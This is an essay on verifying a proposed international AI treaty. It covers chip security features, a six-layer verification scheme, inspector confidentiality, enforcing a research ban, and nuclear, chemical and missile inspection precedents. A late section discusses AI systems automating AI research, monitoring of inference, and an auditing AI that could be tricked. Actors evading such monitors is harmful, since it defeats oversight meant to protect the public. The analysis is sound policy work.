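*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two features that would let the chip itself keep a more exact record. Secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software, which could log what the chip does. Confidential Computing keeps data encrypted except when a program that everyone has approved is using it, and the hardware signs the program's result. Together they could produce a certificate showing, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. In a stricter version, the chip would block any job that broke the rules.

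Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, already offer or plan some form of Confidential Computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined to test a model confidentially. But commercial protection may not withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore considers the current and next generations of AI chips unlikely to be secure enough.

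Fixing the chips would be slow and expensive because software updates usually cannot repair hardware flaws. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust chips from each other's suppliers, or find a way to check that nobody had hidden a weakness in them.

One option is to add a separate security processor to existing machines, inside an enclosure that disables the AI chip if someone tampers with it. Proponents call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could record snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how such processors could, without revealing the data, combine detailed receipts from many jobs into a general statement, such as that a training run stayed below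 a limit. It leaves some problems open, including how to stop an operator from passing off the results of other computation as training data.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They also said the great majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before anyone could use them.

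Those two years have now passed. In late 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity, and monitoring software that can prove nobody has altered it, "do not yet exist". This does not quite refute the estimate. It was about how long the work would take once it began, and a FlexHEG is a somewhat different device. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can already check the configuration of newer chips, but a rival government would have to trust Nvidia. A treaty signed today would have to start with other methods, and every year of delay adds millions of chips that might need retrofitting.

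### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends using several methods because each has gaps. It groups them into six layers, each of which could in principle both check what declared chips are doing and look for undeclared ones. The paper had not yet gone through formal peer review when it was published.

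| Layer | What it relies on | How it protects secrets | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Hardware that the owner cannot secretly alter | Data stay encrypted, and only signed results come out | Basic versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected | Trusted computers analyse the traffic and report only a conclusion | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
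| Physical sensors, with re-runs | Separate meters and a trusted set of computers | Meters do not read files, and re-runs happen in a secured room | Fits existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who are willing to report violations | Staff report privately on a limited set of matters | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | The difficulty of keeping a false story consistent | Both sides agree on the questions beforehand | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
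| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | No agreed protection | Already in use, with uncertain results |

Hardware checks can increase the chance that someone reports cheating, because an operator who wants to defeat them may need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to tamper with the machines, and any of these people could talk. Published lists of contributors to large AI models range from 287 people for GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini, although a secret project could use fewer, especially if AI takes over more of the work.

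The paper calls the layers largely independent, which seems a little optimistic for the technical ones. For example, network taps and physical sensors might both send readings to the same trusted computers, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both. The paper suggests a plausible defence against every evasion it identifies, but it still predicts that determined governments will find ways around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

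The layers are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft calls for monitoring clusters of 17 H100s, far below that scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that checking small projects would require more precise methods and could intrude on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. Moving small clusters into large declared facilities, as the draft proposes, would avoid some of this because inspectors could watch many owners' chips in one place.

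### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

AI companies would not want a rival's inspectors to see their models, code or customers' data, and governments would worry about military secrets. The usual proposal is that inspectors may ask only questions both sides have agreed on, and only the answers may leave the site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a trusted cluster that could work this way. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the computers so it could trust the results. The host would control the space around them, searching people as they leave, blocking radio signals and checking everything sent outside. The cluster would take in the host's model and might release only a "pass" or "fail" result.

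A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so a thousand answers contain at most 125 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, so nobody could steal it this way. But a few bits could still be valuable if they revealed, for example, whether a rival had adopted a certain training method. The host would therefore want to see the questions beforehand, while the inspectors might want to keep some secret so the host could not prepare for them. As a compromise, an approved program could limit what the inspectors can ask without showing the host their questions.

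Meters and taps create a similar problem, since a device that one government installs in another's data centre could be used for spying or sabotage. Both sides could agree on a simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nothing had been added. They could also keep the devices off the internet.

A power probe may reveal more than whether a chip is training, even though it does not read files. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's structure and parameters. A probe that records less often should reveal less, and their own detector worked almost as well at 1/256 of the original recording rate. A treaty could therefore set a maximum recording rate. The site-wide meter in the simulations needs only two readings a second.

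These methods mostly intrude on data-centre owners and their employees. Rahman and Tajdari tested their program on a laptop and some gaming cards, but only to see whether it worked on different hardware. They note that proposals for AI verification generally do not cover consumer devices.

Verification would affect ordinary people mainly when they use online AI services. To re-run a chatbot's answer, the trusted cluster needs the question that produced it, which might be about somebody's illness or divorce. The company may already store such conversations, but a treaty could require it to keep them longer and pass a sample to the trusted cluster. Inspectors wouldn't need to read them or know who wrote them, but the treaty would still have to set a date for deleting them and forbid their use in ordinary police work.

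## How could a ban on research be checked?

The MIRI draft agreement restricts AI research because limits on chips control only one source of progress. Developers also find better methods that produce a more capable model with the same number of chips. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. Another advance like that could make the treaty's limits too generous with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might also need very few chips.

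Checking a ban on research is much harder than counting chips. Scher (2025) called it one of the plan's weak points in a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

### What would be forbidden?

The draft restricts research on better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, better designs for AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Scher and colleagues include chips partly because a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide.

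The treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the technical body review it. It would be illegal to conduct, fund, host, teach or publish banned research. A company could not escape the ban by hiring a programmer in one country to run chips in another.

Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and reported tests mainly on translation, so an official reading a proposal for that research could easily have exempted it. The technical body could reclassify a method later, but people would already have read the paper.

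*Article VIII* of the treaty version on the If Anyone Builds It website is broader than the MIRI draft. It restricts all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning and into training methods designed for consumer hardware. The MIRI draft covers such work only if it would materially advance progress towards ASI or undermine verification. Research into better ways to train small models on a gaming card would be restricted under the website's version, but perhaps not under the MIRI draft.

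### How small can a research project be?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 training improvements that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used. He used each one's original paper to estimate how much computation its experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Either a limit of eight H100s per team or a limit on total FLOP at the level of GPT-2's training run would have ruled out only about half of the improvements.

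Training all the models in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/250 of the draft's approval threshold. On the same assumptions as before, a single H100 could do that in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation, because they rearranged existing arithmetic to run more efficiently and didn't require training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for testing. Tests of ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

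These figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, later tests on larger models and whatever the leading companies keep secret. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical improvement has also been growing, and Barnett calculates that it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. But researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more carefully. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would not slow this research dramatically, and that seems right, at least for the kind he studied.

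In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s. But he points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. A secret team with eight chips could collect promising ideas, but to find out which of them work in large models, it would need many more chips, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing.

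The team might try to run that larger test in a declared data centre. If inspectors compared the code running there with the draft's list of approved methods, they would find a method that wasn't on it, which would suggest that somebody had done restricted research. A list of approved methods is also safer to publish than a list of banned ones, which would tell cheats what to try.

The check does not cover a large secret cluster. It also applies only to experiments that use at least 10²² FLOP, while half of the improvements that Barnett studied took less than about 10²¹. Banned research would be illegal at any size, but nobody would inspect the code for the small experiments where much of that research begins.

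### Whom would inspectors have to watch?

Because small experiments are hard to find, the draft relies heavily on watching the people who could do them. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed in publications about six leading models and got about 2,700. Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough to be counted, so Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total. The number of people who matter most may be far smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a leading model.

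About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies have around a million employees. Millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical skills in AI.

The table shows how many inspectors it would take to interview everyone in each group once a year. It assumes that each interview takes four days of an inspector's time, including preparation and translation, and that inspectors work 220 days a year. Both figures are only illustrations.

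| Group | Estimated size | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | About 90 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | About 1,300 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | About 18,000 |
| People with basic technical AI skills | Millions to tens of millions | About 180,000 for every 10 million people |

A treaty body could plausibly interview the first group every year, and the second if governments paid for a large inspectorate. It could not interview everyone with basic skills. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI, which would make interviewing them manageable.

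Inspectors would first have to know who these people are, and some do not work for an obvious employer. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimated that 403 consultancies, with 3.3 million employees in total, had about 1,100 machine-learning researchers, with a range of about 250 to nearly 3,200. A list of names would also go out of date as students learned the field from papers that are already public. Scher expects researchers without much money or hardware to make slow progress, if any, but he says one of them might discover a completely new approach.

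### Interviews, auditors and monitored computers

Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment, but its presence might discourage the researcher from revealing a government project. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, and they think this could start within a year.

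An interview can expose a violation that a researcher meant to hide. Agreeing on the questions beforehand would protect trade secrets but also make the answers easier to rehearse. Better lie detection would help, and Scher proposes research into it. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their staff, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening.

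Even a fairly good test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 researchers were cheating, and a test caught eight of them but also wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones. Inspectors would have 507 suspects, 499 of them innocent. Scher thinks a weak signal could still be a useful reason to investigate further, but here inspectors would investigate about 60 innocent people for every cheat they found.

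Governments would also track where former researchers work. If thirty leading researchers left their jobs and nobody could find out where they went, other countries would have good reason to ask for an explanation. This check costs little and doesn't require access to anyone's files. However, a government could evade it by inventing jobs for the people in its secret project, and it would miss anyone who held a real job and did forbidden research in the evenings.

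The United States and China would station auditors at organisations whose permitted work resembles restricted research. American nuclear power plants have had similar resident inspectors since 1978. A company such as OpenAI could continue to sell its existing models while auditors talked to its staff and checked its records. Scher would add an AI system that reviews the company's code and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI system.

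Scher's list of 28 possible measures also includes monitoring software on the work computers of high-risk organisations and researchers. Many companies already run such software on employees' machines, but under this measure outside inspectors would oversee it. The MIRI draft does not mention this measure, though it leaves room for others. If governments adopted it, tens of thousands of people might have to work on monitored computers. This would be surveillance software, but only on the work computers of a small profession.

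Monitoring researchers' laptops would also be easy to avoid, because a researcher could use a different one. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers might therefore have to work in secured rooms without personal devices, but they could still use unmonitored computers at home.

Most researchers probably would not try to cheat. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation. Scher also proposes that high-risk organisations submit their research plans in advance and their results before publication. His speculative guess is that a credible ban would reduce work on the most advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If that applied evenly to the 5,000 people at leading companies, it would leave the work of 50 to 500 people. The upper end is more than three times Luan's figure, so a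 government that gathered those people in one place could still have a strong team.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Someone inside a secret project could reveal it even if no inspector knew where to look. The draft treaty would let people report violations anonymously and would cancel any contract that forbids reporting. Members would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents, and a safe route out. Punishing a whistleblower would violate the treaty.

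MIRI describes whistleblower protection as easy to set up because it needs no new technology. The law might need to change, since the 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution and may not clearly cover someone who reported an AI project. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, usually as a share of the resulting fines. But Scher and colleagues note that a foreign government might see such rewards as paying its citizens to betray it.

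Employees can report a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests letting them see some declarations in confidence. A technician who knew the company had declared a building idle could then report that it was full of running servers. This would work less well if three friends were doing the research and all wanted it to succeed.

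### Earlier attempts to control knowledge

Physicists began keeping some nuclear research secret before governments required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld results that could have helped Germany build a bomb, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Keeping the graphite result secret may have made a real difference, but only because the Germans also made a mistake.

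Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used this rule to get a district court order blocking a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court has ruled on whether this kind of secrecy is constitutional.

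There is no public evidence that a terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon. It's hard to say how much secrecy contributed, because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium. A ban on AI research would likewise benefit from both secrecy and control of a physical input, as long as a dangerous AI needed a large number of chips. If a new method required only a few chips, the ban would depend almost entirely on secrecy.

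US export controls on encryption suggest how hard a research ban might be to enforce. Until 1996, the United States classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued that this violated his freedom of speech. A district court agreed, though the case ended without a binding national precedent. By then, encryption programs had spread around the world over the internet. Anyone with an ordinary computer could copy and run them, and the government had no scarce material to control.

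After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists were short of money and might have sold their skills abroad. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid them to do civilian research and kept them in contact with foreign colleagues. Scher and colleagues see this as a model for AI researchers who lose their work under the treaty. Paying AI researchers would cost far more, since the best earn very high salaries, but even $1 million a year for each of 5,000 people would cost only $5 billion a year. Money would be less likely to sway someone who wanted to build superintelligence for its own sake.

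The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but knew little about the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

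The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If it had 30,000 staff for the 14 years from 1975 to 1989, and Pasechnik is counted as the only insider who revealed it, that is one disclosure in 420,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would have about a 1 in 700 chance of exposure over two years. For an even chance of exposure, each staff member would have to be nearly 500 times as likely to talk.

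This comparison is crude and in some ways too pessimistic. Soviet scientists could not travel freely, nobody had promised them asylum, and many knew only their own part of the work. Scher and colleagues also hope that people in a secret AI project would fear what they were building. Still, a treaty that relied on whistleblowers would need people to come forward far more readily than Soviet scientists did.

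### When AI systems do the research

All these checks become weaker if people no longer do most of the research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May. This is fairly weak evidence about who does the research, since a person may have decided exactly what the code should do. But in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

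OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to study. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours by OpenAI's agents still needed human help.

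*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports a less favourable outside test, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, and companies have since released stronger models. Together with the companies' figures, the results suggest that in 2026 AI systems could do much of the labour of AI research but still needed people to choose the questions and judge the answers.

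That is already a problem for a method based on watching a few thousand people. A secret project that once needed 300 researchers might manage with 30, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer who might talk. Scher points out that if AI systems could do all the work, the project would need only chips. Interviews and offers of asylum don't work on models, and a model's owner can make more copies in minutes.

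Even an undeclared cluster might be enough, because running a model takes few chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 GB at 8 bits each, so it would fill about half the memory of sixteen H100s. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 can do useful AI research alone, but a later model of similar size might be able to.

Inspectors would then have to check whether anyone was using AI to do AI research, which means monitoring inference as well as training. In declared data centres, automated filters could look for such work, or chips could run only approved models. Scher also suggests keeping new models from becoming good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. These rules would not affect models people had already downloaded, and no test can yet establish the upper limit of a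 model's abilities.

Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. The draft mostly postpones the problem of AI systems doing research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research. After the changes of 2026, a treaty could not safely rely on that judgement.

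### Free speech and academic work

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how American courts might treat a law that made AI research secret. They conclude that the First Amendment protects academic research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

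That would be difficult for AI. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to the known effects of a hydrogen bomb, but nobody has demonstrated a superintelligence. Although Mark and Scher favour controls on dangerous AI, they find no clear precedent for restricting speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. MIRI published a closely related paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), with a warning that the subject lay outside its team's expertise and that the analysis was only a starting point.

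The draft is vulnerable here because it bans teaching and publishing certain research as well as doing it. A government would probably find it easier to defend a limit on training runs than a ban on lectures. The draft could allow publication, but then every secret project in the world could use any discovery a researcher published.

Many academics share code publicly while they are still writing it, and those in high-risk fields would have to stop. A doctoral student with a better training method might wait months to learn whether she could publish it, or choose a safer subject to avoid the question. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

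Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a ban on chips alone would fail. They want the restrictions to be narrow, with almost no effect outside AI. They also argue that superintelligence would threaten freedom far more than a research ban would, because as few as one to ten people might control it. In his talk, Scher added that governments already forbid some research, such as work on biological weapons, and that AI researchers have unusually few rules.

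The comparison with biological weapons is only partly convincing, because a weapon is easier to recognise than an improvement in AI training that might have many harmless uses. The argument about freedom depends on how likely superintelligence is and who would control it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has much less reason to accept interviews and secrecy now.

Better procedures could reduce the harm. American courts are more willing to accept a licensing system if it has clear standards and quick decisions, lets applicants appeal to a judge, and makes the government justify any refusal. The draft's article on research would let researchers ask what the ban covers, but it would give them no right to challenge the answer in court.

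## Have inspections worked before, and would states accept them?

Most of the checks described so far require governments to let foreign inspectors into places they would rather keep private. Governments have agreed to this before in treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles, and Scher and colleagues borrowed many of their rules from those treaties. Inspectors were good at checking what countries had declared but much worse at finding what they had hidden, and when inspectors did find something, other governments often failed to stop it.

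### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. During these checks, called safeguards, inspectors compare the uranium or plutonium at a site with the site's records, much as they would compare chips with records under a chip ban. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved material between visits.

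In a typical recent year, the IAEA made about 3,000 inspections and other visits, covering some 1,300 sites, on a regular safeguards budget of around €150 million. That would buy roughly 6,000 H100 AI chips, so money would probably not be the main obstacle to inspecting data centres.

Chips should also be easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them one by one and read their serial numbers. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error there would be 80 kg a year, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb.

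Good accounting of declared nuclear material did not reveal Iraq's secret attempts to enrich uranium. Inspectors checked the declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found nothing wrong, though some of the secret work was in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, a UN resolution let inspectors go anywhere, and they uncovered the programme within months with help from a defector and American intelligence. On one visit, they photographed lorries driving off with enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

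The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. These states declare much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and inspectors can visit more locations at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, in which a few microscopic particles may show that somebody enriched uranium in the building. AI training leaves no comparable trace, so once the owner has removed the chips and destroyed the disks, inspectors would find only the room and its power cables.

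Inspectors did better in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite images also pointed to two undeclared waste sites. Scher and colleagues cite this as a case in which a member state's intelligence led the IAEA to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the problem in less than a year, which gave other governments thirteen years to act before the test.

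### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed worldwide to more than 72,000 tonnes. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants up to about 240 times a year, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses.

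Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure in 2013, and by June 2014 it had handed over the stockpile it declared. In 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks in 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that the government had therefore either hidden some sarin or made more. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new government began helping the inspectors. According to the OPCW (2026), a team visited a Syrian military base in January 2026 to examine undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. The search is slow even with a willing government. In March 2026 a representative of the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, told the Security Council that inspectors could not safely reach sites littered with unexploded bombs, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting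 on 3/10/26* (2026).

For cases like Syria's, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. Inspectors must be inside the site within about five days of giving notice, although the host can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms they see.

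No challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is on public record. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described the idea as uncharted territory, and the OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness for one 28 years after the convention took effect. Ukraine has accused Russia of using chemical weapons on the battlefield, but it asked the OPCW's council to investigate their use, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*.

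Governments have understandable reasons for not requesting inspections. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors arrive too late or search the wrong building, a cheating state can claim that it has been cleared. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. A right that nobody has used in nearly thirty years probably deters very little. AI inspectors would do better to use theirs early and often, on sites that arouse only mild suspicion, so that a request does not amount to a public accusation.

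### Missiles and the factory gate

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to ban all nuclear tests, partly because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. By 1987 they trusted inspections enough to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

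The treaty let each side keep inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years. Up to 30 Americans lived at Votkinsk, in Russia, because the plant there still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and could X-ray the contents and have a few canisters opened each year. They did not need to see inside the factory. Soviet inspectors did a similar job outside a plant in Utah.

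Each country could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, and later 10. Once inspectors had named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there. Inspectors could choose only from a list of sites that the treaty covered. American negotiators had wanted the right to search anywhere, but they backed away from this when the Soviets seemed ready to agree, partly because American intelligence agencies and defence companies didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings.

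The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing and deploying a new missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019. New START, a separate treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. New START expired in early 2026 without renewal, according to Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment. An AI treaty would therefore have to introduce intrusive inspections between great powers just as the last of the old ones have lapsed.

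### How AI chips compare

| | Amount that matters | What can reveal it | Civilian use | Time needed to misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb, by the IAEA's measure | Radiation and dust | A few reactors (power stations mostly use weaker fuel) | One to several weeks to make the parts of a bomb |
| Chemical weapons | Tonnes for use in war | Residues in soil and blood | Almost none, though many ingredients are common | Hours if the weapons are ready |
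| Banned INF missiles | One | Size, launchers and test flights | None | Minutes if ready to launch |
| AI chips | 17 H100s for a covered cluster | Heat and power use, at large sites | Very large | 1.2 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with 10,000 H100s |

AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make. Few countries can produce either, so inspectors can start counting at a small number of plants. But an H100's processor is about three centimetres across, small enough to carry out of a factory in a pocket. Gate checks designed for something as large as a missile would miss it, so inspectors would have to count chips inside the factory at each stage of production. This would reveal more of the manufacturer's secrets.

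The chemical industry is the closest precedent for the civilian side. Thousands of companies handle chemicals that could go into a weapon, so the convention sets thresholds that usually exempt a plant making a few kilograms from inspection, but not one making many tonnes. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents works similarly. However, switching uses is easier for a data centre, which can go from running a chatbot to training a model by loading different software. A chemical plant cannot quickly switch to making sarin without new equipment and a lot of danger to its staff.

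The IAEA times its inspections partly by how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a bomb. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium not yet used in a reactor, it aims to detect a diversion within a month. Monthly visits would be far too rare for a site with 10,000 H100s, because it could reach the treaty's training limit in a little over a day. Large sites would need permanent inspectors or meters, as the gate at Votkinsk had.

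The consequences of a violation are harder to compare. A state that secretly builds one nuclear bomb makes the world more dangerous, but other states have thousands and can deter it from using the bomb. The MIRI draft would fail if anyone built even one superintelligence, and no earlier inspection system has met that standard. But if dangerous AI needs far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's training limit leaves room for error, and inspectors could miss an illegal cluster of 20 chips without catastrophe.

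### Could the United States or China block an inspection of itself?

The MIRI draft agreement includes a version of the challenge inspection. Any member can request one, but the executive council must approve it by consensus. The inspected state must then give access within 24 hours, and during that time others may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The inspected state and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, whom they would choose from lists drawn up in advance. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections of this kind a year.

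| Rules | Where inspectors may go | Time to gain access | Yearly limit | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Nuclear-related locations, and some others to take samples | Usually 24 hours' notice | None | Nobody lawfully, but the state can refuse and face the IAEA's board |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Anywhere | Up to about five days | None | Three-quarters of the council, without the two states involved |
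| INF Treaty | Listed sites | Nine hours after naming the site | 20, later 15 and 10 | Nobody |
| MIRI draft | Any suspected site | 24 hours after approval | 20 | Any member of the council |

Since the council would initially consist of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of itself or an ally by withholding its consent. The draft doesn't require a member to abstain when the site is its own. A council finding that somebody had broken the treaty would presumably need consensus too, so an accused council member could also block that. The two countries would together pay for the regular budget, which would give each of them a less visible way to weaken inspections.

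Scher and colleagues say their council "emulates" the IAEA board, which oversees nuclear safeguards, but none of that board's 35 members has a veto. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The draft allows the AI council to add other powerful states, and each new member would have its own veto and its own allies to protect.

The veto seems to me the worst flaw in the draft's inspection rules, and it would be fairly easy to repair.

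The INF Treaty is a better model for a council of two than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because removing the accused from the vote, as the convention does, would leave only the accuser. Each country could have the right to inspect up to 20 sites in the other every year without anybody's approval, and the limit would protect both from harassment. Other members could go through a larger council that excluded the states involved. With the yearly limit in place, the draft's consensus rule adds little protection against frivolous requests.

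The 24-hour deadline is ambitious but reasonable. In that time 10,000 H100s could do about 86% of a banned training run, so the inspection is better suited to finding a hidden site than to interrupting a run in progress. Nobody could remove a large data centre's cooling plant and substation in a day, but the owner of a 100-chip cluster could load its thirteen servers into a lorry and drive away before inspectors arrived. The 24 hours also start only when the council calls for the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision.

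Twenty inspections a year would be enough if good intelligence had already narrowed the search. But checking all 300 false leads from the earlier example would take fifteen years if inspectors could rule none of them out by other means.

### What separate intelligence would make up for

Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto by having the United States and China run separate verification efforts with their own intelligence services. The treaty's technical body would have to give both countries everything it received, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection reports. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, and not to hide things from them deliberately. The American–Soviet treaties contained similar promises.

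If China vetoed an inspection of a building in Sichuan, American analysts could still compare satellite images with the chip register, intercept communications and look for a defector. The refusal would also be some evidence of a violation, and would give the United States a reason to watch the building closely and demand an explanation. It would not be proof, since China might want to protect a military laboratory that complies with the ban.

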